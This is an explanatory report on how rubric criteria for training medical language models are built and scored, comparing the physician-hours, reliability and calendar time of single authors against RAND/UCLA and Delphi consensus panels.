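# Physician consensus or a single author: what each costs and delivers when writing rubric criteria to train medical AI

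## How rubrics train a model, and why so many criteria are needed

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, each of which a grader can mark as met or not met. Developers use rubrics to test and train language models on questions that have no single right answer, including many health questions. A person who asks a chatbot about a headache may need reassurance, dosing advice, a follow-up question or an ambulance, and two good answers may have little wording in common.

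Each statement is a criterion, and it usually carries points. One physician can write a criterion alone, or a panel of physicians can rate it, see a summary of each other's ratings and rate it again, much as expert groups do when they draw up clinical guidelines. The panel adds more expert judgement but takes far more of the experts' time. Training sets can contain tens of thousands of criteria, so the choice between a single author and a panel matters a good deal. It depends first on what a criterion does to a model during training.

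### From marks to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the scoring rule can be a simple check of whether the final number is correct or the code passes its tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces that check with a rubric. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers and a second language model graded them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the resulting reward as a weighted sum, in which each criterion contributes its weight times the grader's mark.

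Most versions then divide that sum by the points available. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, score answers by the rule of HealthBench, OpenAI's test set of 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 physician-written criteria:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the point value of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The numerator adds up the points for every criterion the answer meets, including penalties. The denominator adds up only the positive point values, which is the most any answer could earn, so a perfect answer scores 1 whether its rubric has five criteria or thirty. When a developer trains a model on this score, it is called the rubric reward.

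In an invented case, a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin has had a headache since yesterday and asks whether ibuprofen is safe. Ibuprofen is a poor choice because taking it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. A physician writes four criteria, the last of them negative, and the model writes four answers.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
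| Advises against ibuprofen because of bleeding risk with warfarin | +8 | met | met | | |
| Offers paracetamol (acetaminophen) as the usual alternative | +6 | met | met | met | |
| Says that a sudden severe headache, a blow to the head or confusion calls for emergency care | +6 | met | | | met |
| Tells the user that ibuprofen is safe to take | −10 | | | | met |
| Total points | | 20 | 14 | 6 | −4 |
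| Reward (total divided by 20) | | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

The training algorithm now compares the answers with one another. The common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. As Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, set it out, GRPO gives each answer an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

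(A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The mean in the example is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.52, so the advantages are roughly +1.06, +0.48, −0.29 and −1.25. The update makes the wording in answers A and B more likely and the wording in C and D less likely, within limits on how much one step can change the model. Answer C's wording becomes less likely even though it recommended a sensible drug, because the other answers earned higher rewards on average. If all four answers had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, such ties rose from 2.8% of groups in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third, mostly because every answer in the group had reached full marks. A useful rubric therefore needs criteria on which the model's answers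 differ.

Negative criteria can push an answer's score below 0, so rubric designers must decide whether to raise such scores to 0. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a company's evaluation of its own medical assistant, does this for each answer. In one case, about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding would not stop, the assistant's answer earned 7 points for mentioning fluids and lost 10 for failing to send the user for emergency help. It scored −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12, which was raised to 0. Shi and colleagues apply the floor only to the average over all conversations. The difference is modest in a test but could matter more in training. If each answer had a floor of 0, answer D above, which tells a warfarin patient to take ibuprofen, would earn the same reward as an answer that said nothing useful, and the model would get no signal that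 answer D is worse. Gunjal and colleagues avoid the problem by wording pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), and Zhu and colleagues have the grader mark each point as correct, missing or wrong, worth 1, 0 or −1.

A machine has to do the grading because there are so many answers to mark. Zhu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 5,166 prompts, with an average of 11.49 criteria per prompt. That takes about 475,000 marks per pass through the data, and they made three passes. Physicians can write the criteria once and leave a model to apply them. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of faults in medical benchmarks, describes this as the method's attraction. This reuse also makes careful writing important, because a mistaken criterion pushes the training in the same direction every time the prompt comes up, while a grader's random errors partly cancel out over many answers.

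### Why criteria follow the prompt

Good medical answers differ in content from patient to patient. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) compares two patients who are short of breath. One has gained weight and struggles to breathe lying down, which suggests heart failure. The other has had a cough and fever for three days, which suggests a chest infection. They need different questions and different advice. A short list of general criteria, checked by a large panel and applied to every prompt, would cost much less, but a criterion that fits both patients can require little more than "takes a relevant history", and the grader must then work out what is relevant.

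*When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of errors that rubric grading misses, describes this as a trade-off between coverage and specificity. General criteria cover matters that are hard to spell out in advance, such as whether a treatment is appropriate, but they depend on the grader's own medical knowledge and make its marks noisier. "Gives safe medication advice" would cover most of the warfarin rubric, but it would be only as reliable as the grader's knowledge of drugs, which a physician who writes "advises against ibuprofen" has already supplied.

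Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of general criteria worked less well as a reward than criteria generated for each prompt, which they attribute to the requirements and common mistakes that the general list left out. The best evidence that general criteria can work comes from *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026). They grouped physician-written criteria from HealthBench by meaning and reduced them to 29 reusable ones, and training on these was competitive with training on the originals. But this is limited evidence that a short list costs less, because physicians had first written the thousands of specific criteria it was distilled from, and a model still had to pick out the 11 or 12 relevant to each prompt. Applying all 29 to every prompt lowered the scores of every model tested. One criterion, for example, calls for "a combination therapy", which is not appropriate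 for every prompt. Some criteria also depend heavily on the grader, such as the requirement that an answer "include the correct differential diagnoses" (the conditions that could explain the symptoms).

In most training sets, each criterion applies to only one prompt, so the total is the number of prompts times the number of criteria per prompt. A model trained on a few dozen prompts learns only those prompts, so developers use thousands. Each criterion should test one thing so that the grader can give a clear yes or no, and a full answer to a health question involves perhaps 10 to 30 such things. Three thousand prompts would then need 30,000 to 90,000 criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts, which implies between 140,000 and 400,000 criteria.

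These totals count each use of a criterion on a prompt as a separate instance, which affects the cost because a criterion shared across prompts can be reviewed once. Of the 59,378 instances in the dataset of Zhu and colleagues, 49,046 are specific to their prompts. The other 10,332 come from two criteria, one on factual correctness and one on appropriateness, attached to all 5,166 prompts. A panel that reviewed those two criteria would have covered 17% of the instances, but it would have had to review the remaining 83% individually.

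### What physicians agree on

A formal consensus process uses fixed rules to turn many experts' opinions into one group judgement. The oldest is the Delphi survey, which dates from the 1950s. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* (MacFarlane and Zierhut, 2025) describes panellists rating a list of items by questionnaire without knowing who else is on the panel, so that nobody defers to a senior colleague. The organisers send back a summary of the ratings, often with comments, and the panellists rate the items again. There are usually two or three rounds of rating. An item is accepted if it reaches a threshold, such as 80% agreement, which the organisers should set before they see any ratings. In the RAND/UCLA method, the other main procedure in medicine, panellists rate alone, meet to discuss the results and then rate alone again.

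The definition of consensus should include the threshold. MacFarlane and Zierhut cite a reanalysis of several Delphi datasets under 25 published definitions of consensus, in which the share of items that "reached consensus" ranged from 0% to 84%. They also report that panellists drift towards the majority even when the majority is wrong. Consensus is fairly good evidence that a statement is sound, but not proof. In the medical sense, a consensus criterion is one that several physicians have endorsed. The word also has a looser use in machine learning. The "consensus rubrics" of Zhu and colleagues are criteria that three language models proposed independently, with no physician involved.

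When physicians endorse a criterion, they may be agreeing on any one of three things. In the warfarin example, they can agree that the paracetamol criterion is medically right, because paracetamol is the usual alternative. They can agree that it matters enough for this prompt to deserve 6 points out of 20. And they can agree that a given answer meets it, which is harder to judge if the answer says only that "a pharmacist may suggest something like paracetamol".

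Experts can agree that a criterion is valid without agreeing that it is relevant or necessary. Zhu and colleagues asked two medical experts to rate criteria for 17 questions without knowing how each set was produced. Nearly all the criteria from every source were medically valid, but both experts judged 99.3% of those from the three-model procedure clinically relevant, against about 86% of those from a single model. The rest of the single model's criteria were usually true but irrelevant. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense, since a statement about headaches can easily be true without being relevant to the question. Raters using the RAND/UCLA method also judge these qualities separately, first rating whether a treatment is appropriate and then, in an optional further round, whether it is necessary.

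Agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion is the hardest to get. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had marked the same answer against the same criterion. Physicians had already endorsed all the criteria by consensus, but the markers still disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences between criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, which suggests that better wording would help only a little. Most of the variation was specific to the particular case, and physicians disagreed mainly over answers of middling quality. A panel can therefore spend months deciding whether a criterion is right and important without making it easy to apply. *Are We Grading Properly?* makes the related point that a single physician's authorship may support a criterion's medical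 accuracy but does not show that the criterion measures what it should.

### What a criterion costs

The cost of any review has a part that arises once and a part that grows with the number of items. If $F$ is the cost of starting, $c$ the cost of each further item and $n$ the number of items, the total is

$$\text{total cost} = F + c\,n$$

For a consensus panel, $F$ includes recruiting the panellists, searching the literature, agreeing the rules and drafting the questionnaire. For a physician who writes alone, it may be little more than an hour of instructions. $F$ can make up most of the total cost when there are a few dozen items, but with tens of thousands the total depends almost entirely on $c$.

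The natural unit for $c$ is the physician-hour. Panels need many of them because every member rates every item in every round. If ten panellists each spend one minute per item in each of two rounds, one item takes 20 physician-minutes. Thirty items then take 10 physician-hours, and 30,000 items take 10,000 physician-hours.

Reviewers can lower the total by deciding shared items once or by having fewer people read each item. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well models summarise clinical evidence, takes the first approach. Its physicians review the rubrics for 65 questions, but they decide the five criteria common to all the rubrics only once, which replaces 325 decisions with five. Shi and colleagues had fewer people read each item when reviewing model-written answers for a training set. Five clinicians split 25,000 answers between them and then swapped portions twice, so every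 answer was reviewed three times. That comes to at least 75,000 readings, or 15,000 per clinician, which would take each of them 250 hours at one minute per reading. The procedure included no group ratings or agreement threshold.

Calendar time can be a misleading measure of effort. Yang and colleagues contrast the two experts who validated their 29 criteria over several weeks with the 262 physicians who contributed to HealthBench over 11 months. The difference is real, but the two experts were checking a summary of criteria that the 262 had already written, and neither figure measures the hours worked. Calendar time also depends on how the work is organised. Physicians who write alone can work in parallel, so doubling their number roughly halves the wait. Consensus rounds have to run one after another, and each lasts until the slowest panellist replies. A panel of 20 that allows three weeks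 for each of three rounds needs nine weeks, even if each member spends only an hour per round. Sixty physicians writing alone could put in the same 60 hours in one morning.

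## A RAND/UCLA panel: the physician-hours behind each rated item

Researchers at RAND, a non-profit research institute in California, and at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method in the mid-1980s. They wanted to measure how often doctors performed unnecessary procedures and how often patients went without procedures they needed. Clinical trials could seldom supply a standard for this, because many procedures had no good trials and the existing trials did not cover the range of patients doctors see in practice. The researchers therefore used panels of experts, who read the available evidence and then judged detailed patient scenarios one at a time.

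Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001) describe the procedure in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, with enough detail about the time each step takes to calculate the physician-hours per item. The European Commission funded the manual and RAND published it. Its figures are planning advice from people experienced with such panels, so a first attempt could well take longer. Fitch and colleagues advise newcomers to observe a panel before running their own.

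### From the literature to the first ratings

The organisers start by reviewing the evidence on one procedure in detail. Meanwhile, they draw up a list of indications, which sorts potential patients by symptoms, medical history and test results. One indication for coronary revascularisation (surgery or a catheter procedure that restores blood flow to the heart) covers a patient with severe angina despite the best drug treatment. Two of the patient's coronary arteries are diseased, but not the first part of the left anterior descending artery. The heart pumps out 30% to 50% of its blood with each beat, a stress test was very positive, and the surgical risk is low to moderate.

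The organisers then recruit 7 to 15 experts, often on the recommendation of medical societies, and send them the literature review, the list of indications and a set of definitions. Reading this material takes each panellist 5 to 10 hours. The panellists then rate every indication alone at home on a scale from 1 to 9, without considering cost. A 1 means the expected harms greatly outweigh the expected benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. A 5 can mean either that harms and benefits are about equal or that the panellist cannot judge. Fitch and colleagues expect a panellist to rate 150 to 200 indications an hour, or one every 18 to 24 seconds, and they allow four to six weeks for this first round.

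### Detecting agreement without forcing it

The panel then meets for one or two days under an experienced moderator. Each panellist receives a sheet showing how the group rated each indication, with the panellist's own rating marked. They focus on the indications where ratings diverged, and can change the list or the definitions if these are unclear. After discussing each chapter of the list, the panellists individually rate its indications again.

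Panellists do not have to agree. Fitch and colleagues explain that the two rounds are meant to separate real clinical disagreement from disagreement caused by tiredness or misreading the scenario. Discussion can remove the second kind but should leave the first. Broder, Gibbs and Yermilov (2022), in *An Adaptation of the RAND/UCLA Modified Delphi Panel Method*, describe a panel on immune thrombocytopenia, a disease that leaves patients with too few platelets. Panellists understood "major bleeding" and "minor bleeding" differently until they had discussed the terms, whereas a platelet count needed no discussion. Broder and colleagues also note that because the second ratings are private, the moderator can leave an argument unresolved and move on to the next item. The original Delphi surveys, by contrast, continued for repeated rounds until a consensus emerged.

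The organisers classify each indication by the median of its second ratings. The procedure counts as inappropriate for that patient if the median is from 1 to 3, uncertain if it is from 4 to 6, and appropriate if it is from 7 to 9. If the panel disagreed, the indication counts as uncertain whatever its median. A nine-member panel usually counts as disagreeing when at least three panellists rated the indication from 1 to 3 and at least three rated it from 7 to 9.

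In the invented example below, nine panellists rate one indication. After the first round, the three lowest raters realise they overlooked the words "despite the best drug treatment". The last row shows the result if they had instead read the scenario correctly and thought the operation too risky.

| Ratings | Sorted from low to high | Median | Rated 1–3 | Rated 7–9 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
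| First round | 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 7 | 3 | 5 | Uncertain (disagreement) |
| Second round, after a misreading | 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 | 7 | 0 | 7 | Appropriate |
| Second round, after a real dispute | 2, 2, 3, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 3 | 5 | Uncertain (disagreement) |

The median is 7 in every row, so reporting only the median would hide the dispute. The "uncertain" class is therefore useful in itself. Brook and Kamberg (1993), in *Appropriateness of the Use of Cardiovascular Procedures*, suggest that researchers run trials on indications that panels rate uncertain but doctors often treat. A developer who put rubric criteria through the same process could drop the uncertain ones, or give them few points, to avoid training a model to take one side of an open medical question.

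### The cost of 1,000 indications

Suppose nine panellists rate 1,000 indications and each meeting day lasts eight hours. The other figures in this calculation come from Fitch and colleagues.

| Step | Hours per panellist | Physician-hours for nine | Physician-minutes per indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the literature review | 5–10 | 45–90 | 2.7–5.4 |
| First ratings, at 150–200 an hour | 5–6.7 | 45–60 | 2.7–3.6 |
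| Meeting of one or two days, with second ratings | 8–16 | 72–144 | 4.3–8.6 |
| Total | 18–32.7 | 162–294 | 9.7–17.6 |

The panel therefore requires roughly 160 to 290 physician-hours, or 10 to 18 physician-minutes per indication. With 7 panellists the range would be about 130 to 230 hours, and with 15 it would be 270 to 490.

Each panellist gives between two and four working days. The whole project takes at least six months if the organisers need a new literature review, so most of that time goes on work the panellists do not do. The table leaves out the panellists' travel and the hours of the staff who review the literature, draft the list and run the meeting. If any of those staff are physicians, the true number of physician-hours is higher.

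Reading is the only step in the table that takes the same time however long the list is. The meeting time is also partly fixed, because experts who have flown in for a day will usually use the whole day. The time per item therefore rises steeply when the list is short. If the same nine people read for 5 hours and met for one day to rate only 100 indications, they would spend about 120 physician-hours, or 73 minutes per indication.

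### Why the figure is so low

Panellists can make a medical judgement in eighteen seconds only because the indications form a grid. A sample rating sheet on the manual's cover is for patients with severe angina and low to moderate surgical risk. Its rows combine four patterns of artery disease with three levels of heart function, and its two columns are for angioplasty and bypass surgery. That makes 24 ratings for patients who are otherwise alike. After rating the first row, a panellist only has to consider what a weaker heart would change in the second.

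Broder and colleagues argue that the grid improves the judgements as well as speeding them up. Experienced physicians often decide by intuition and may judge a whole case by one feature, such as the patient's age. When neighbouring scenarios differ in only one or two features, the physician has to consider whether each feature matters. This explanation is plausible, but Broder and colleagues support it with general research on reasoning and do not compare the grid with another format.

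Rubric criteria rarely form a grid. To judge whether "advises against ibuprofen" belongs in the rubric for the warfarin patient, a physician must first read that patient's conversation, and the next conversation may be about a child's rash. One literature review serves all 1,000 indications for a heart procedure, but a training set that covers most of medicine would need many reviews or have to do without them.

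The panellists also rate items that other people have written. The 10 to 18 minutes cover only the group's rating of a finished scenario, not the time spent thinking of it and wording it. Thinking of criteria and wording them is most of the work for a physician who writes a rubric alone. Deciding whether a treatment suits a type of patient is also like deciding only whether a criterion is medically right, and not how many points it is worth or how it should be marked.

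Fitch and colleagues warn that a panel will have difficulty with more than about 2,000 indications. At that length, each panellist needs 10 to 13 hours for the first ratings alone, and a two-day meeting leaves 29 seconds to discuss and re-rate each indication. Lists easily grow this long because each added variable multiplies the number of indications. For example, adding a test result with three possible values triples the list.

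In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels*, the panels rated 2,894 scenarios. When the researchers matched the records of 1,020 real operations to the best-fitting scenarios, they needed only 259. The other 91% described patients who did not appear in the sample, so the panels spent about 11 times as many physician-hours per scenario used as per scenario rated. A larger sample would have used more of the list, but the result still complicates any comparison with rubrics, because a panel has to cover possible patients in advance, whereas a criterion written for a real conversation is certain to be used.

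### What the meeting changes

The meeting takes nearly half of the physician-hours, so the size of its effect on the results matters. In *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness*, McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (1996) followed a Dutch panel of cardiologists and heart surgeons who rated 1,126 indications for angioplasty and bypass surgery in two rounds. Agreement increased between the rounds. Most appropriateness ratings stayed the same, but a significant number changed from equivocal to definite.

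McDonnell and colleagues also checked whether each panellist's ratings were consistent with one another. Individual panellists were slightly inconsistent, but the panel as a whole was very consistent, as one would expect, because one person's slip rarely moves the median of many ratings. A single author who writes hundreds of criteria will make some slips, with no other ratings to offset them. McDonnell and two of the other researchers later helped to write the RAND manual, so they were close to the method they assessed. Their check also tested only whether the ratings were consistent, not whether they were correct.

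Broder and colleagues list nine panels, five of which met by video because of the pandemic. The last column of the table below divides the panellists' combined time in the meeting by the number of items in the first round. It leaves out the time they spent on reading and on both rounds of rating, which they did separately.

| Topic | Format | Panellists | Meeting hours | Items in first round | Items in disagreement, before and after | Meeting minutes per item |
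|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long cancers stay undetected | Video | 10 | 6 | 624 | 13% → 1% | 6 |
| Neurotrophic keratopathy (an eye disease) | Video | 11 | 7 | 735 | 40% → 6% | 6 |
| Immune thrombocytopenia | Video | 10 | 6 | 432 | 20% → 10% | 8 |
| Sickle cell disease, severity classes | In person | 10 | 9 | 640 | 64% → 32% | 8 |
| Sickle cell disease, emergency pain care | In person | 10 | 9 | 606 | 67% → 43% | 9 |
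| Bile duct cancer, stents and catheters | In person | 15 | 6 | 480 | 38% → 10% | 11 |
| Parkinson's disease, "off" episodes | Video | 12 | 7 | 432 | 67% → 32% | 12 |
| PIK3CA-related overgrowth (a genetic disorder) | Video | 13 | 7 | 217 | 19% → 17% | 25 |
| Cushing's disease, follow-up intervals | In person | 11 | 6 | 85 | 34% → 11% | 47 |

The four panels with more than 600 items spent 6 to 9 physician-minutes per item in the meeting, close to the 4 to 9 calculated above for 1,000 indications. The Cushing's disease panel, with only 85 items, spent 47 physician-minutes on each. A short list lets a panel discuss every item properly, but each item takes several times as many physician-minutes.

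Disagreement fell in all nine panels, and the median share of disputed items dropped from 38% to 11%. These figures may overstate the improvement. Three of the panels changed their lists after the discussion, including the one on PIK3CA-related overgrowth, which went from 217 items to 115, so the two percentages do not describe the same items. Panellists may also have moved towards the majority without being persuaded. But in both sickle cell panels, about a third or more of the items were still disputed at the end, which suggests that at least those panellists felt free to keep disagreeing.

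The video meetings lasted 6 to 7 hours, split into blocks of 2 to 4 hours on consecutive days. The in-person meetings lasted 6 to 9 hours, so the discussion itself was not much shorter by video. Most of the time saved was travel time, since panellists usually arrived the evening before an in-person meeting. The shorter blocks also let them keep some of their clinic hours. Broder and colleagues call the video format cost-effective and efficient but report no costs. All three work for the Partnership for Health Analytic Research, a consulting firm, and they ran the panels they describe, so they have an interest in the format's reputation.

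Other online panels have saved time by leaving out parts of the method. Sparks, Klamerus and colleagues (2022), in *Planning and Reporting Effective Web-Based RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Panels*, reviewed 12 studies and found that only five had followed every step. Five gave panellists no report of the group's first ratings, and six either held no discussion or did not mention one. The lists were much shorter than RAND's, with a median of 48 items. Even so, the process took a median of 12 weeks in the seven studies that reported its length. A developer who reads that a RAND/UCLA panel approved a set of criteria should therefore check that the panellists saw one another's ratings and discussed them.

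### How closely separate panels agree

If a panel's verdict reflects medical knowledge, a second panel with different members should reach the same verdict. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) tested this in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*. They assembled three nine-member panels for coronary revascularisation and three for hysterectomy, choosing members at random from experts nominated by specialty societies. The three panels for each procedure independently rated the same scenarios.

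On whether revascularisation was inappropriate, pairs of panels agreed about 94% to 96% of scenarios. For hysterectomy the figures were 88%, 70% and 74%. Percentages like these can flatter a method, because two panels that call almost nothing inappropriate will agree on most scenarios by chance. Shekelle and colleagues therefore also calculated kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

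Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For inappropriate use, kappa was 0.52 for revascularisation and 0.51 for hysterectomy, which is usually described as moderate agreement. An agreement rate of 95% and a kappa of 0.52 imply that chance would have produced agreement on about 90% of the scenarios. The panels agreed much more closely on which patients revascularisation was necessary for, with a kappa of 0.83.

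The differences grew when Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to patients who had actually had the operations. The proportion of cases classified as inappropriate varied by 100%, so the strictest panel's criteria rejected about twice as many operations as the most lenient panel's. The proportion classified as necessary varied by only 20%. Shekelle and colleagues called the method "far from perfect" and concluded that its criteria can help to compare groups of patients but should not by themselves direct an individual's care. Their criticism is more credible because several of them had helped to develop the method or went on to write its manual. Their caution about individual care is also relevant to rubrics, since a grader applies each criterion to one person's conversation. Even after two rounds of rating, a panel of nine physicians would still keep some criteria that another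 nine would have rejected.

Washington, Bernstein and colleagues (2003) later compared these in-person panels with a fourth panel for each procedure, which worked entirely by mail. The mail panels matched the in-person panels about as well as the in-person panels had matched one another. For the 1,000 indications in the estimate above, two rounds of rating at home with no meeting would take about 135 to 210 physician-hours, compared with 160 to 290 for an in-person panel. The reduction is modest because the panellists still have to read the evidence and rate every indication twice.

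Panels agree more when the evidence is stronger. Broder and colleagues cite a review in which panels agreed on 90% of ratings when they could draw on randomised trials, but on only 70% to 80% when the evidence was weaker. Where such trials exist, a single careful author who looked them up might often reach the same answer as a panel. Where the evidence is thin, one physician's opinion is a poor guide and a panel has more to add, but its ratings depend more on who is on it. A panel's opinions are at least stable over time. According to Broder and colleagues, when the same panellists repeated their ratings six to eight months later, the correlation with their earlier ratings was above 0.9.

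Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012), including Shekelle, reviewed the studies of the method as a way to detect surgery that doctors perform too often or too seldom. They stated their conclusion in the title, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity*. The strongest evidence of validity comes from patient outcomes. Broder and colleagues describe research on heart disease patients whom a panel's criteria had identified as likely to benefit from revascularisation. Those who had the procedure were less likely to die or have angina than those who received only drugs. A prospective study at three London hospitals and a later analysis of trial data gave similar results. In the hospital studies, doctors had chosen the treatments, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, for instance if doctors avoided operating on the frailest patients.

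## Delphi surveys and guideline committees: calendar time and limits on the number of items

A Delphi survey omits the meeting that takes nearly half of the physician-hours on a RAND/UCLA panel. Organisers can recruit from a dozen countries without paying for travel, but the rounds take weeks, and some panellists lose interest.

### One survey, round by round

Jorm, Minas and colleagues (2008), in *First aid guidelines for psychosis in Asian countries*, wanted to establish how a member of the public should help someone who is becoming psychotic. They searched websites, books, manuals and journal articles for advice, and a working group turned it into 211 short statements. The group did not judge the advice, so two contradictory statements could both appear in the questionnaire.

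Jorm and colleagues invited 59 clinicians from Asian countries, and 28 took part. All were medically qualified and most were psychiatrists. They rated each statement on a five-point scale from "essential" to "should not be included". A statement entered the guidelines if at least 80% of the panel rated it essential or important. If 70% to 79% did, the panellists were shown the percentage and rated the statement again in the next round. With 28 panellists, 23 or more votes led to acceptance, 20 to 22 to another round, and 19 or fewer to rejection, so a few people could decide whether a statement was included.

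The panellists' comments led to eight more statements. Only 22 panellists answered the second round and 21 the third. By then, 128 of the 219 statements had reached the threshold. One of the researchers wrote these up as a continuous text, which went back to the panel for approval.

Jorm and colleagues do not report how long the panellists spent. If they worked at the speed of a RAND/UCLA panel, 18 to 24 seconds per rating, the first round took 30 to 40 physician-hours, or 8 to 11 physician-minutes per statement. The later rounds added less because they covered only new and borderline statements. The physician time per statement is therefore close to that of a large RAND/UCLA panel. The survey's panellists had no literature review to read or meeting to attend, but there were three times as many of them.

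A quarter of the panel had left by the third round, and drop-out alone can produce a consensus. Suppose 20 of 28 panellists (71%) endorse a statement. If two of those 20 and four of the eight who disagreed leave before the next round, 18 of the remaining 22 (82%) endorse it, so the statement passes although nobody has changed their mind.

The verdicts also depended on who was on the panel. An earlier panel from English-speaking countries had rejected or never seen 49 of the 128 statements that the Asian panel accepted. Jorm and colleagues could explain many of these differences, for example by the fact that the English-speaking panel included patients and carers, who had rejected some statements that its professionals endorsed. But the differences on 20 statements seemed to reflect real disagreement. The Asian guidelines recommend more persistence in persuading someone to accept help, and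 put less emphasis on confidentiality. A rubric criterion about confidentiality could therefore reach 80% agreement on one panel and fall short on another. The Asian panel's members may also have agreed with each other partly because they had all attended the same training programme in Melbourne.

### Where the weeks go

*Recommendations for the Inclusion of Autistic Children in Community-Based Physical Activity Programmes* (Ryan, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed timetable. The 22 panellists were mostly academics and people who work in sport, not physicians, but the procedure was typical. Panellists had one week to answer each questionnaire and received two reminders. The researchers then took up to two weeks to analyse the answers and write the next questionnaire. When 50% to 75% of the panel agreed on a question, the researchers sent it back with the level of agreement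 shown. The three rounds took three months.

Each questionnaire took about half an hour, so a panellist who answered all three spent roughly 90 minutes over those three months. The panel spent at most 33 hours on the main rounds and agreed on 16 recommendations, or about two hours of expert time for each. This is much more than in the psychosis survey, partly because the first questionnaire consisted of 18 open-ended questions. The panellists had to come up with ideas as well as rate them, which makes the work more like writing a rubric.

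In a three-week cycle, the panel has one week and the organisers have two. A longer questionnaire adds little time if panellists can still finish it within their week, but an extra round adds three weeks, however few items it contains.

### A trial of a survey without rounds

In a real-time Delphi, panellists see the group's ratings as soon as they enter their own, and can change their answers while the survey is open. Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, compared this format with a three-round survey in a randomised trial. The trial was part of the COHESION project, which was choosing a core outcome set for treatments of neonatal encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function in newborns. A core outcome set lists the results that every trial in a field should measure, such as survival or seizures.

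Quirke and colleagues randomly assigned 222 parents, health professionals and researchers to a three-round or a real-time Delphi survey, 111 to each. Both groups rated the same 87 outcomes from 1 to 9, and later five more that participants had suggested. The three-round group saw charts of the previous round's ratings at the start of the second and third rounds, while the real-time group saw the current charts after each answer. Seventeen people completed the real-time survey before it opened to everyone else, so that the charts would not start empty.

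An outcome was "in" if at least 70% of participants rated it from 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% rated it from 1 to 3, or if more than 70% of the parents rated it from 7 to 9. It was "out" if no more than half of every group rated it from 7 to 9.

| | Three rounds | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| Time open, including recruitment | 20 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Participants who completed the survey | 60 of 111 (54%) | 92 of 111 (83%) |
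| Outcomes in | 50 | 65 |
| Outcomes undetermined | 30 | 21 |
| Outcomes out | 12 | 6 |
| Standard deviation of ratings, first → final | 2.17 → 2.08 | 1.92 → 1.87 |

The real-time format took six weeks less and kept many more participants. It was also less work for them, since they didn't have to come back for a second and third round. In the three-round group, 85% completed the first round, so nearly all the difference in completion came from the later rounds.

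The ratings hardly converged in either group. In the real-time survey, more than 85% of scores never changed. Quirke and colleagues nevertheless suggest that convergence may be better in real time, because the standard deviation fell from 2.07 to 1.68 among participants who changed a rating. This comparison is weak because the real-time figures include only people who changed a rating after seeing the group's view, while the three-round figures also include people who didn't. Across all ratings, the spread fell by 0.09 with three rounds and by 0.05 in real time. Neither format changed many minds, which is a reason to prefer the quicker one.

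However, real-time feedback may lead late participants to defer to a majority that a few early ones established. Among participants who changed a rating, the earliest recruits closed about 78% of the gap between their first score and the group's final average, while the latest closed all of it.

The two groups reached the same verdict on 67 of the 92 outcomes, and neither group included an outcome that the other excluded. These results give a kappa of about 0.49, close to the 0.51 and 0.52 that Shekelle and colleagues found between separate RAND/UCLA panels judging inappropriate procedures. Changing the format may therefore have affected the verdicts little more than changing the participants would have. The real-time group gave the more favourable verdict in 23 of the 25 disagreements, but that could be because its raters were slightly more generous.

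### Long lists and lower response rates

Gargon, Crew and colleagues (2019), in *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates*, examined 31 Delphi surveys for core outcome sets. In most surveys, at least 80% of the panellists invited to the second round of voting completed it. This response rate was 1.4 percentage points lower for every 10 extra items (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.5) and 0.8 points lower for every 10 extra panellists. The number of rounds had no clear association with the response rate.

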